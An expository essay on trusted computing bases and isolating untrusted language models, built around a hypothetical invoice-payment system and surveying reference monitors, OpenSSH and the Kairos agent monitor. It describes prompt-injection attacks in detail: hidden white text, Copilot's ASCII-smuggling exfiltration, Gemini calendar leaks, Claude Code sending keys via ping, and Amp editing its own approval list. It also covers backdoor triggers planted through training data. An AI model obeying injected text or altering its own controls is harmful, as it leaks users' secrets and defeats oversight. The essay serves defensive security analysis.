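# Whether an untrusted language model makes the system around it untrusted

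## What it means for a component or a system to be trusted

In computer security, a trusted system is one that people rely on to keep to a stated rule, so that its failure would break the rule. The parts of such a system rarely deserve equal reliance. A growing number of these systems contain a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and nobody can predict its output in every case. Security engineering has two answers to whether one such part makes the whole system unreliable. Under the weakest-link rule, a system deserves no more reliance than its least reliable part, which Oliver and Kuure (2026) write as a minimum over the components in *Modelling Trust and Trusted Systems*. The other answer is to isolate the doubtful part behind a barrier so that nothing it does can break the stated rule, and the rest of the system remains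 as trusted as before.

Official guidance gives some support to both views. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes the weakest-link rule, but only as a "conservative assumption". A builder may claim that the whole system is more trustworthy than the rule implies if they state the goal clearly and provide credible evidence. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) recommends isolating parts of a system to limit how far one can influence another, and warns that every interface between them can weaken the separation.

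### An invented payment system

A hypothetical company has 400 approved suppliers and receives 200 invoices a day by email. A language model reads each invoice and extracts the supplier's name, the amount due and the bank account. It sends this record to a payment service, a conventional program that transfers the money according to fixed rules.

An invoice arrives with an extra line containing an instruction to send the payment to an attacker's account. The line is in white type on a white background, so no clerk would see it, but the model receives it with the rest of the text.

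The company wants its system to follow three rules. It must pay only approved accounts, which are those belonging to the 400 suppliers. It must pay only correct amounts. And it must keep each supplier's prices and bank details secret from the other suppliers.

Each of these rules is a security policy, a statement of what a system must never do or must keep secret. NIST defines a policy more formally, as a set of rules for which active parts of a system may perform which operations on which passive parts, within a stated scope. The system does not protect anything the rules leave out. If the company had written down only the rule about accounts, an approved supplier could bill ten times the agreed sum without breaking any policy.

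Engineers usually sort policies into confidentiality (only the right people learn the information), integrity (only proper changes and actions happen) and availability (the system works when people need it). The rules about accounts and amounts concern integrity, and the rule about supplier data concerns confidentiality. Nothing on the company's list concerns availability, so a system that pays nobody satisfies every rule on it. A model that returned 200 blank records a day would be useless but would breach no stated policy. A company might also care about things outside these three categories. Neumann (2004), in *Principled Assuredly Trustworthy Composable Architectures*, a study for the US defence research agency DARPA, counts the three as only part of what security requires, and includes reliability, performance and survival under attack among the things a system may have to deliver.

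### Trusted and trustworthy

In ordinary speech "trusted" is praise. In security engineering it is closer to a warning. A trusted component is one whose failure could break the policy, whether or not it deserves that reliance. A trustworthy component is one for which evidence shows that reliance is deserved. People often trust things that are not trustworthy, Neumann observes, because they have no alternative, or are naive, or never noticed that they were depending on the thing in the first place. (He also records the slogan on an old T-shirt from around the National Security Agency: "In trust we trust.")

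Oliver and Kuure distinguish trusted from trustworthy in their study of remote attestation, in which a server requests proof of what software another machine is running, checks the proof, and then decides how to treat the machine. They call a machine trustworthy if it can supply evidence that someone can check. Whether the machine is trusted depends on the decision made about it, which can lag behind the evidence. In their worked example, which has six levels of trust, a machine that passes every check on its identity and software still gets only the second-highest level if it is new to the network.

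Evidence of that kind would help the invoice company less than it might hope. Attestation could establish that the company's server runs exactly the model file it bought, but not what the model does when it reads a line of white text. To learn that, the company has to watch the model work. NIST points out that people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation can justify declaring an arbitrary system secure. If the model reads 10,000 invoices, fifty days' worth, without a mistake, the company has learned something about invoices like those, but rather little about one that a thief has carefully written.

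### The parts that a policy depends on

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a policy is all the components the policy depends on. Everything outside the TCB can misbehave, even maliciously, without breaking the policy. Engineers try to keep the TCB small because somebody has to examine everything in it.

In the simplest version of the invoice system, the payment service makes whatever payment the record specifies. The TCB for the rule about approved accounts then contains the payment service, the operating system under it, and the model, because a wrong account number from the model sends money to the wrong place. The payment service's ten years without a fault do not change this. NIST states the general principle in its guidance on dependencies that a more trustworthy component that comes to depend on a less trustworthy one effectively drops into the lower class.

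The rule about secrecy gives a different result. Suppose the model sees one invoice at a time, keeps no memory of earlier ones, and has no access to the supplier database. The model then cannot reveal another supplier's prices, however the white text is worded, because it has no access to them. For this policy the model is outside the TCB, but the code that starts a fresh session for every invoice is inside it.

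Now suppose that a developer adds the full list of 400 suppliers and their bank details to every request, to help the model match misspelt company names, and that the model also writes the payment reference each supplier receives. A supplier could then hide an instruction in its invoice to copy another supplier's details into that reference. Adding the list has moved the model into the TCB for secrecy, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

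So whether a system is trusted depends on the policy. Each policy has its own composite trust level, meaning how far people can rely on the whole system to uphold that policy. A single grade for the invoice system would average a rule that the model can break with one that it cannot, and would not describe either rule accurately. Neumann attaches much the same condition to any measure of trustworthiness, which he considers meaningful only if the requirements are well defined and reasonably complete, and if somebody can evaluate them accurately.

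### Why engineers call a language model untrusted

To the software around it, a language model takes in text and returns text. The input, called the prompt, combines the developer's instructions with the material the model has to work on, here an invoice. The output may be an answer for a person to read, a record for another program, or a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to carry out an action such as sending an email or moving money. The model does not carry out these actions itself.

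*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which a model calls tools in a loop until it has finished a task. If a user asked for every mention of some event in recent emails, with a summary saved to a file, the model would request a search, several retrievals and a write to the disk. The invoice reader only produces one record for each invoice. But the payment service acts on that record, so producing it is in effect an action.

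A component is untrusted if designers assume it could behave in any way, including the way an attacker would choose. They make this assumption as a precaution, without needing proof that the component is bad. Prompt injection, tampered training and ordinary error are each a reason to make it about language models.

Prompt injection is text in the data that the model treats as an instruction, like the white line on the invoice. It works because instructions and data reach the model in one stream of tokens, the word fragments a model processes. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes a similar fault in older telephone networks. The switches took their commands as tones on the same line that carried voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Signaling System 7, a redesign that became standard in the 1980s, fixed this by giving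 commands a separate channel, so tones on the voice line no longer controlled the switch.

Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form. Programmers can stop it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the contents of the field as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent fix is available for language models. A database engine handles commands and stored data differently, so programmers have a boundary to enforce. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, without consulting a record of who wrote which words. Software outside the model can keep such a record by attaching integrity labels to values. In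 his example, which closely resembles the invoice case, a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview.

Developers can train models to put the developer's instructions first, or mark the untrusted part of the prompt. David C accepts that these methods make attacks harder, but doubts they will ever eliminate the vulnerability. He prefers to think of the model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse and that may use its employer's privileges on their behalf.

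Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the openness that permits prompt injection also makes models useful. A tool's documentation has to change a model's behaviour, or the model could not learn to use the tool. Similarly, the words on an invoice are supposed to determine what the invoice reader records. They distinguish harmful influence from useful influence by where the text came from and how much it changes, but a model has poor means of judging the source. The thief may not need injection at all. He could send a plain forged invoice with his own account number printed in the usual place. A flawless model would copy the number into the record, and the bare payment service would pay him, so even perfect reading would not enforce the rule about approved accounts.

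An attacker could also tamper with a model before it is put to use. A model learns its behaviour from a large body of text that its buyer will never inspect. Someone who added chosen examples to that text, or altered the finished model, might plant a behaviour that appears only on a signal. For example, the model might report a particular account number whenever the footer of an invoice contains a certain phrase. The invoice would then contain no instruction to find, and the buyer's tests would pass unless they happened to include the phrase. This worry is older than language models. MITRE, the American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of weaknesses in software and hardware, lists reliance on an insufficiently trustworthy component as a weakness of the whole product, and names hidden functionality among the possible results. A buyer of conventional software may be able to check for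 this by reading the code, but a language model is often not fully interpretable, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, so inspecting it may not reveal whether it has been tampered with. Most models may well be free of planted behaviours, but the buyer still lacks the evidence that would make this one trustworthy.

A model can make ordinary mistakes without anyone intending harm. It might take the subtotal for the total, or misread a smudged digit in a scan. The company can estimate how often this happens but can't predict which invoices the model will get wrong. Many systems also choose among likely next tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. If the model gets the amount wrong on one invoice in a thousand and the company processes 200 invoices a day, it will make one wrong payment every five days on average, on an invoice that looks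 like the others.

Only prompt injection and tampered training assume an attacker, and an error rate is a poorer guide to losses when there is one. If mistakes are accidental, a company can budget for an error rate of one in a thousand by multiplying it by the typical size of a mistake and setting the money aside. An attacker, however, deliberately chooses invoices that are likely to cause mistakes. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a reference monitor (a mechanism that checks every access) that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, which leaves 1% for somebody to exploit. Suppose that the white text on the invoice works only one time in a hundred, and that each attempt is independent. A thief who sends a hundred such invoices has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of at least one success. A real thief would probably do better, since he can reword the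 text whenever he learns that an attempt has failed.

A model like that is already inside the TCB of many systems, according to Christodorescu and colleagues, who think that provable defences on so unpredictable a base may be impossible. They also describe a growing body of work that treats the model as untrusted and puts the enforcement into conventional software around it. But calling the model untrusted does not by itself protect the system. "Trusted" describes what a policy depends on, while "untrusted" describes what the designers are prepared to assume, so one component can be both. The bare invoice system has this defect, because the payment service will send the money wherever the model's record specifies, even if the designers label the model "untrusted" in every diagram.

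## The weakest-link rule and the systems it describes

Oliver and Kuure write the weakest-link rule as a formula. An element, e, may be a chip, a program or a whole machine, and A(e) is the level of trust it earns when somebody checks its evidence. If an element e1 contains two others, e2 and e3, the trust in the whole is

A⁺(e1) = min{A(e1), A(e2), A(e3), …}

The list includes the container e1 as well as its contents, because a machine can be faulty even when all its parts are sound.

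The weakest-link rule is easy to accept when everything else depends on the bad part. Oliver and Kuure work through an "evil maid" attack, in which an intruder replaces a laptop's firmware (the software that starts the machine) while the laptop is off. When the owner turns it on, the laptop can still prove its identity, because the intruder did not touch the security chip that holds its key, but it fails the firmware check. Oliver and Kuure combine the two results by taking the lower one, which is the bottom of their scale. This seems right, since even a genuine laptop is not partly safe when it runs an intruder's firmware.

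On Oliver and Kuure's scale, a system can score lower than any of its parts. One level is for an element that has proved its identity but supplied no measurement of its software, and another is for an element with a good measurement but no signature. Neither guarantee includes the other, so the two levels are not ranked against each other. Their minimum is the highest level below both, which in Oliver and Kuure's example is absolute failure, the lowest level on the scale. A machine with one part of each kind would therefore get that level, though neither part does. Biba's rule for data uses the same minimum, so a value computed from several inputs takes the lowest trust level among them. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies this rule to the text a model reads.

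Oliver and Kuure state the formula and then object to it. Their example is a hospital ventilator whose main board has a security chip and can sign evidence about itself. Its other parts, such as the gas sensor, can report a serial number but cannot prove the number is genuine. Under the formula, the ventilator deserves no more trust than its gas sensor. In practice, whoever checks the ventilator deals only with the main board, and may decide to trust the whole device because the board can protect its integrity "in some way".

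They admit that their model does not capture this. A board that vouches for its sensors creates a local logic of trust inside the device, which they call "not easily handled" and leave to future work. In category theory, the branch of mathematics they use, the standard way of combining two objects only gives the minimum again.

The objection depends largely on what "in some way" means. The board might compare the gas sensor's readings with those of a second sensor and sound an alarm when they disagree. Or it might pass the readings on unchanged and only keep the sensor out of the inspector's sight. The inspector sees a healthy board in either case, but only the comparison justifies a higher grade. If the board just passes the readings on, a false reading reaches the patient, and the minimum is the correct grade for that ventilator.

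### Trust levels and failure rates

Taking the minimum is different from calculating reliability, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the invoice system has five conventional parts that each work correctly on 99.9% of invoices, and a model that produces a correct record for 95%. A payment comes out right only if all six parts work. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.999^5 × 0.95, or about 94.5%, so the company can expect about eleven wrong outcomes a day among its 200 invoices. The minimum of the six figures is 95%, which would mean ten.

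The gap between the two calculations widens as a system grows. With fifty conventional parts instead of five, the product falls to about 90.4%, while the minimum stays at 95%. Even without the model, fifty parts at 99.9% would give only 95.1%, so together they are about as unreliable as the model alone.

The product also assumes that the parts fail independently. If the five conventional parts failed only on invoices where the model failed too, the system's reliability would be 95%. If no two parts ever failed on the same invoice, the failure rates would add up, leaving 94.5%. When every part is necessary, the minimum is therefore an upper limit on the system's reliability, and it is a mistake to quote it as a cautious estimate.

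Trust levels such as "identity proved, software unmeasured" and "new to the network" cannot be multiplied. A level records what evidence exists about a part, which may have little to do with how often the part works. The ventilator's gas sensor might give correct readings for ten years and still have the lowest trust level, because it cannot prove its identity.

Both calculations share an assumption, which is that nothing between the model and the outcome can stop a bad output. The mathematics builds this in. Adding another element to a list can never raise its minimum, and multiplying by another probability can never raise a product. Under either formula, then, no safeguard could ever improve a system, however good it was. That is plainly false. If the company added a check that caught nine in ten of the model's bad records, the share of invoices with a bad record reaching the payment service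 would fall from 5% to 0.5%, though the model would be no better than before. (A clerk would have to deal with the records that the check stopped, and a thief who can retry is a harder case than honest mistakes.)

One can check whether the assumption holds for a particular system by imagining that an attacker writes the model's output. In the bare invoice system, the attacker can enter any account and any amount, and the payment service will pay. Improving every other part of the system would not help the company enforce its rules about accounts and amounts.

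The minimum slightly overstates how far the system can be trusted to keep the rule about accounts, since an ordinary forged invoice can break that rule when no component has malfunctioned. It understates how far the system can be trusted with the rule about secrecy, at least while the model sees only one invoice at a time.

### Whether the model belongs to the trusted computing base

If an attacker in the model's place could break a policy, the policy depends on the model, and the model is in the TCB. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this the normal condition of agents, systems in which a model calls tools to carry out a task, and they stress that a model is an odd foundation to build on. They compare it with the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor will not run anything stored there. Programmers can rely on that bit because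 it works every time. Training a model never to do something gives a weaker assurance, which holds only with some probability that varies with the input and the surrounding context.

Christodorescu and colleagues also note that a model computes with continuous quantities, so an attacker can use optimisation methods to search for an input that looks harmless but causes a violation. Conventional software has a discrete set of instructions with clear boundaries, which makes such a search harder. They add that an agent acting as the guard might itself try to evade the policy, since trained models sometimes exploit loopholes in the goals people set them.

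*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also puts the model in the TCB, which it defines as the components whose compromise undermines the system's security. Its list starts with the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). It also includes the software that runs and confines tools, the store of passwords and keys, and the software that indexes a company's own documents.

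Both papers appear to contradict themselves. Christodorescu and colleagues define the TCB in an appendix as the code and data whose integrity an attacker cannot affect. A model that reads a thief's invoice does not meet that definition. Dehghantanha calls the model an "untrusted code generator" in the same paragraph as the list, and requires validating its output before running it.

Most of the contradiction comes from using "the TCB" in two senses. The term can mean the parts that a policy does depend on, or the parts that a careful designer would let it depend on. One can therefore say that a model is in the TCB of today's agents and also that it should not be there.

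Protecting the weights and system prompt on Dehghantanha's list from tampering does nothing against prompt injection, because the white text on an invoice changes neither. Including the weights in the TCB also implies that some harmful outputs will get through validation. If validation caught every output that could break a policy, tampered weights could not break that policy, and there would be no need to list them.

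*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* left the model in the TCB and asked how anyone could get guarantees from it. Earlence Fernandes and Somesh Jha also contributed to a later paper, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which treats the model as untrusted from the start. In that paper, the TCB consists of the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. A more robust model can reduce what these components have to handle, but security must not depend on the model alone. Yet the paper's appendix describes the model in Microsoft's Copilot as part of the TCB. The two statements are compatible if the first is about how people should build agents and the second is about how Microsoft had built Copilot.

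Several designs from 2026 follow the recommendation. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), *AgentKernel* (2026) and *CONTINUITY* (2026) place the model outside the trusted computing base (TCB) and leave conventional software to decide which of the model's requests take effect. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) claim that their confinement holds whatever the agent does. Shkolnikov distinguishes more finely between policies. He offers a proof that untrusted text cannot authorise an action, but he can only measure how often such text distorts the model's answer.

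If the TCB is defined as everything a policy depends on, it includes any model that a policy relies on, even if the architecture places that model outside. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* allows some policies to depend on a probabilistic classifier, for instance to decide whether data is sensitive, but keeps the classifier outside the TCB too. Conventional software then enforces the classifier's decisions. If the policy is that sensitive data must not leave the company, and the classifier labels a payroll file harmless, the software will correctly let the file out, and the policy will be violated.

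### Eleven attacks on working agents

Christodorescu and colleagues describe eleven attacks on real agents and identify, for each, which of five established security principles the system violated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies the same eleven, with these totals:

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Secrets do not reach untrusted places, and untrusted text does not steer trusted actions | 11 |
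| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | A monitor checks every request | 3 |
| TCB tamper resistance | Nothing untrusted can alter the trusted parts | 2 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by the people who use, configure and write it | 2 |

The smaller totals are uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. The table omits two violations that the text lists for the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and one that it lists for an attack on ChatGPT's memory. The score of eleven out of eleven for information flow is partly due to the definition, because nearly every successful prompt injection lets untrusted text influence something it should not.

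The collection is also one-sided. All eleven attacks succeeded, and at least eight come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the earlier paper. When a conventional control stops an injection that the model followed, there is less reason to blog about it. These cases therefore can't show how often controls work, but they do show what an attacker needed besides a model that follows injected instructions.

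The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email, began with a message that contained a hidden instruction. When the user asked Copilot about the message, the model read the instruction too. Copilot then searched for other sensitive information, encoded it in invisible characters, a method called ASCII smuggling, and put it in a harmless-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker.

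The model's weakness explains why Copilot obeyed a stranger's message. It does not explain why a request to summarise one message came with the power to search the others, or why the reply could contain invisible text and a link to the attacker's server. If Copilot had had access to that one message and nothing else, the deceived model could have written a false summary but could not have leaked the user's other email. (If the policy had been that summaries must be accurate, the model's weakness would have been enough to break it. Nothing stands between a summary and the person who believes it.)

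Christodorescu and colleagues propose blocking hidden data in links and asking for the user's approval whenever the agent touches sensitive data. They expect these measures to provide incomplete protection, partly because nobody can list every safe web address and partly because the model remains in the trusted computing base (TCB).

In January 2026 The Hacker News reported that Miggo Security had found a similar flaw in Google's Gemini. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description. When the victim later asked Gemini an innocent question, such as whether there were any meetings on Tuesday, Gemini read the invitation, summarised the victim's private meetings for a day, created a new calendar event with the summary in its description, and gave the victim a harmless answer. The victim did not have to click on anything. The flaw has since been fixed.

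Here too the attacker needed more than a model that follows instructions in an invitation. Gemini only needed permission to read the calendar to answer a question about Tuesday's meetings, but it could also add events without asking the user first. The leak also required calendar settings that let the attacker see the new event, as many companies' settings did. If the settings had hidden the event, he would have learned nothing even if the model had followed his instructions. The model would still have added an event that the user never asked for, so a policy against unauthorised changes to the calendar would have failed under either setting, while a secrecy policy would have failed only if the attacker could see the event.

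In some of the eleven cases, the product had a control in the right place, but the control had a gap. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but mistakenly exempted ping, a command that tests whether another machine responds. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and send them out through ping. The attack on Cursor worked only if the developer had switched off the approval step for the relevant tool, or for nearly everything. Both results fit a modified weakest-link rule, in which the weak link is the control and the model only exposes its weakness.

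An attack on Amp, a programming agent from Sourcegraph, targeted the control itself, a list of commands that Amp could run without approval. The list was in a settings file that Amp could edit, and the attacker injected an instruction to add their own commands. Write permission on that one file had put the model inside the TCB. Making the file read-only for the agent would have closed that route, although Christodorescu and colleagues warn that such fixes don't provide a general guarantee.

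Two more cases came from familiar faults in conventional software. A terminal program acted on control codes in a model's output, and a web browser ran a script that DeepSeek's model had decoded from an uploaded file, which let the attacker take over the user's account. Web developers had to guard against the second fault, cross-site scripting, long before language models existed. If the terminal and the browser had treated the model output purely as text, both would have been safe even with models that were just as easy to fool.

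So the model's weakness was not enough by itself in any of the eleven attacks or in the Gemini case. This is reassuring only if somebody could have supplied the missing control, and the attack on ChatGPT Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, gives reason to doubt that. A malicious page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, led the agent to a second website where the user was already logged in. The agent copied the user's personal details from that site and pasted them into a page the attacker controlled. A user might well want such an agent to open pages, copy and paste, and a rule against these actions would leave the agent with few uses.

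Christodorescu and colleagues reject asking the user to confirm every step, because the user may have neither the expertise nor the patience to judge. They would prefer to confine the agent or track where its information came from, but they consider building either control for a model like this an open problem. Both are difficult because nobody wrote down in advance which sites the task should involve or which details could go where. The invoice company has an easier problem, because it can write its missing control down as a list of 400 accounts.

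## Isolation: guarantees that hold whatever the model does

Suppose the company puts that list inside the payment service, which then refuses any record whose account number is not among the 400 approved ones. If the model outputs the thief's account number, the thief gets nothing. If it outputs the wrong supplier's number, the service pays the wrong supplier, but it still pays an approved account. No record the model could produce would make the service pay an unapproved account, so the company can rely on this rule without knowing anything about the model.

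The same reasoning gives a general test. Write the system as C[M], where M is the model and C is the controls, meaning everything else: here the payment service, its list, the operating system and the code that starts each session. The test for a policy P is whether

C[M] upholds P for every possible M.

If P holds for every possible M, the model is outside the TCB for P, and the company only has to trust C to trust that the whole system upholds P. Otherwise, the company has to trust the model for P.

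A system that fails the test may still work well, because the model installed in it may never behave like the one that breaks the policy, but somebody then needs evidence about that particular model. A system that passes needs no such evidence, because the test covers every possible M, including models that nobody has built, models with exact information about how C works, and models that misbehave only when a phrase appears in a footer months later. The company only has to read the payment service's code and confirm that it makes the comparison before every transfer.

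The invoice system now passes for accounts but fails for amounts, since a model that added a zero to every total would break that rule. For secrecy the result still depends on whether the supplier list is in the prompt. (The same list is a safeguard inside the payment service and a liability inside the prompt.)

The argument has two easily overlooked premises. The first is that C has not changed since somebody read it. If the company later lets the model add suppliers to the list, the model can break the rule by adding the thief's account, even though the comparison still works. The second is that the model can affect the rest of the system only through its record. If the model's program could overwrite the payment service's memory, reading the payment service's code would prove very little. Engineers isolate the model to prevent this.

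### Proofs against any attacker

Programming-language researchers prove guarantees of this kind and call the property robust safety. A program is safe in their sense if a specified bad sequence of events never happens, and robustly safe if that remains true whatever other code it is combined with.

*Robustly-Safe Compilation, or Efficient Secure Compilation* (Patrignani and Garg, 2018) gives the example of a card payment function that deducts an amount from an account, requesting a PIN first if the amount is over 10 euros. The policy is that the balance never falls by more than 10 euros without a PIN request. The function appears to obey this policy when read, but hostile code in a lower-level language could set the amount to 500 euros and jump past the check. The function may therefore be safe in ordinary use without being robustly safe.

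*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a related paper on secure compilers, defines a partial program as robustly satisfying a property if it satisfies the property when linked with any adversarial context. This definition becomes the test above if "controls" replaces "partial program" and "model" replaces "context".

Patrignani and Garg limit "any" attacker to those whose code cannot refer to the memory locations that the component must protect. Without this condition, an attacker could overwrite the account balance, and only trivial properties would hold. The condition is an assumption in the mathematics, but something has to enforce it in a real machine. Patrignani and Garg's compilers rely on the machine that runs the compiled program to provide this protection, and one of them targets memory isolation modelled on Intel's SGX, a processor feature that seals off a region of memory.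 *Robust Safety for Move* (2021) sets a similar condition for code in the programming language Move. Trusted code keeps its guarantees against any attacker only if somebody has verified its properties by proof and encapsulated it so that outside code cannot reach its internal data.

An agent often has to run code that a stranger wrote. *System M* (2015) presents a logic for proving that a program remains safe while it runs an adversary's code, provided the program takes adequate precautions.

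These proofs concern small formal languages, and a payment service on a full operating system is much harder to reason about. But they hold for any attacker, whatever its motives or intelligence, including a language model behind a fixed interface.

### Anderson's reference monitor

Engineers had a practical version of this idea long before the proofs. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A panel of experts it consulted concluded that no commercial system could do this safely. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) took the main threat to be a malicious user with legitimate access who could run any program he liked. Designers now make a similar assumption about a model.

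His answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program may do. One can draw the list as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might reach, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
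- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson adds that if the system suspends the check for certain programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements themselves. A developer who exempts a component from the check for speed has therefore made that component trusted.

He applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer running an operating system called GCOS III. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write a file, though, the program had to call GCOS III, most of which ran with the register's check switched off. The machine therefore did not always invoke its monitor. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely.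 Testers had also broken into it several times.

Every team of friendly attackers known to the panel had succeeded, but Anderson, like NIST later, did not think a failed attack would prove a system secure. He wanted a proof that the design was secure and then a demonstration that the machine matched the design. His reference monitor still assumes that the system identifies each user correctly, that the building and the communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works.

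### OpenSSH and web browsers

OpenSSH, a program for logging into remote computers, shows how isolation works for a component that engineers expect to fail. Its server needs root, the highest level of privilege on the machine, to log people in. It also has to interpret messages from people before verifying who they are, so a mistake in the code that reads those messages could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

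*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes dividing the OpenSSH server into two processes. An unprivileged process handles all data from the network. According to OpenSSH's documentation, before login this process can access only an empty directory and runs under its own account instead of root. A privileged process, the monitor, carries out whatever requires root and decides whether each login attempt has succeeded.

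If an attacker takes complete control of the unprivileged process by sending a malformed message, he controls a program that has no access to files and can only send requests to the monitor. He can claim to have logged in, but the claim has no effect because the monitor itself decides whether a login succeeded. The code that reads network messages is therefore no longer in the TCB for the policy that a stranger never gets root.

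The monitor remains inside it, and it could have bugs too. Engineers at Sun Microsystems wrote, in a comment that survives in the source code of illumos, an operating system descended from Sun's, that the monitor handles a smaller protocol than SSH itself and so is "hopefully" less likely to contain exploitable bugs. They accepted the principle of privilege separation but disagreed with OpenSSH's design. The word "hopefully" is fair, since a smaller program is easier to check but its size alone doesn't guarantee that it is free of bugs.

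There is also evidence that the division worked. Provos and colleagues report that it stops known attacks on earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some that exploit bugs nobody knew about when they built it. Patching known bugs could not have stopped those attacks. In his announcement of the project, *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety*, Provos considered third-party libraries one source of bugs, and a language model from an outside supplier is in a similar position.

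Web browsers face a harder version of the problem because they routinely run strangers' code. Modern browsers such as Chrome interpret a page and run its scripts in a separate process, the renderer. The operating system denies the renderer direct access to the user's files. If a page needs a file, say for an upload, the renderer sends a request to the main browser process, which lets the user pick a file and hands over only that one. An attacker who takes over the renderer can make the same requests the renderer could, but needs another bug, in the main process or the operating system, to reach the user's other files.

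Here too, the result depends on the policy. If one renderer handles pages from both a bank and a malicious site, the sandbox protects the user's files but may not protect the bank's page from the malicious one. Browser makers therefore began giving different sites separate renderers. No renderer sandbox prevents a page from displaying a fake login form, because pages are allowed to display forms.

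### Kairos, a monitor around an agent

Hempel and colleagues built Kairos to put a whole agent behind a reference monitor. They designed it mainly for programming agents, which can write and run scripts. A monitor that checked only the agent's declared tools would miss what those scripts did.

Kairos puts the agent's tools, memory and processes inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. (Anderson's study had already considered giving each user a virtual machine under a small controlling program.) Three channels connect it to the outside:

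- The file channel gives access to the project folder. Changes go to a separate layer that the agent sees as the real folder, while the original stays as it was.
- The network channel sends all traffic through a proxy, which decrypts each request and can hold it back.
- The control channel is a terminal that delivers the user's task and returns the answer.

A tool call and a script the agent wrote itself look the same from outside, because both end up as file operations or network requests. Hempel and colleagues claim three guarantees that hold whatever the agent does and whatever the monitor decides. Every effect that leaves the microVM passes through the monitor. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it. An effect the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

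These guarantees depend on the microVM, the monitor and the host computer, which together form the TCB. They also depend on there being no way out of the microVM that bypasses the monitor. Most of the strongest models run on their providers' servers, so Kairos treats the connection to the provider as internal and lets its traffic through. Hempel and colleagues assume that the provider does not collude with the attacker, and point out that running the model inside the microVM would remove this assumption. When the model runs on the provider's servers, keeping the user's code secret also depends on the provider, which receives whatever the agent includes in its prompts. The guarantees do not cover escapes from the microVM, hidden channels, loss of service, or harm from the text of the agent's answer.

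A system that controls the exit must still decide what to let through. Kairos first applies written rules and refuses anything they forbid. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a web address, come from a trusted source and any sensitive data is cleared for that destination. It defers everything else to a human or, in the experiments, to a separate language model that has no tools and sees the user's task and a record of the agent's actions.

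The agent can often keep working while a decision is pending. In Hempel and colleagues' example, the agent follows an online guide and installs a script that runs whenever the agent commits code (saves a version of the project). Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would break ordinary work, but this one is malicious. Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its code, the script runs inside the microVM and tries to send out the user's private key. The rules block the request, and the deciding model, which now has good evidence against the script, discards it before it reaches the real folder.

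Hempel and colleagues tested these decisions on three collections of simulated tasks with injected instructions:

| Collection | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (standard tasks) | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn (open-ended tasks) | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
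| AutoDojo (attacker rewrites failed injections) | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

AgentDyn and AutoDojo each report their own undefended figures. The agents were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all well behind current models, and each configuration ran only once.

These figures measure how well the rules and the deciding model tell good effects from bad ones. They do not test the microVM, because the tools in all three collections are simulated objects in memory, with no real files or network. Hempel and colleagues therefore used an adapter to turn each tool call into an event for the monitor. The three guarantees could all hold while 2.7% of attacks succeeded, because in each of those cases the monitor would have seen the harmful effect and released it.

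The deciding model mostly makes the agent more useful. When Hempel and colleagues removed it and refused every doubtful effect, the agent completed only 42.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, half as many as before. The success rate of attacks did not change measurably, so the rules were stopping most of them. On AutoDojo, the attacks that still worked exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the deciding model mistook the attacker's text in that document for the user's wishes. An attacker who knew more than whether each attempt had succeeded might exceed the 8.8% success rate.

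The rules do not guarantee secrecy for every possible M. They recognise sensitive data by matching text, so they could miss a private key that the agent encoded before sending it to an approved address. For this part of the system, Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent follows injected instructions but does not deliberately disguise values. If the agent does disguise values, they claim only the three guarantees about the exit.

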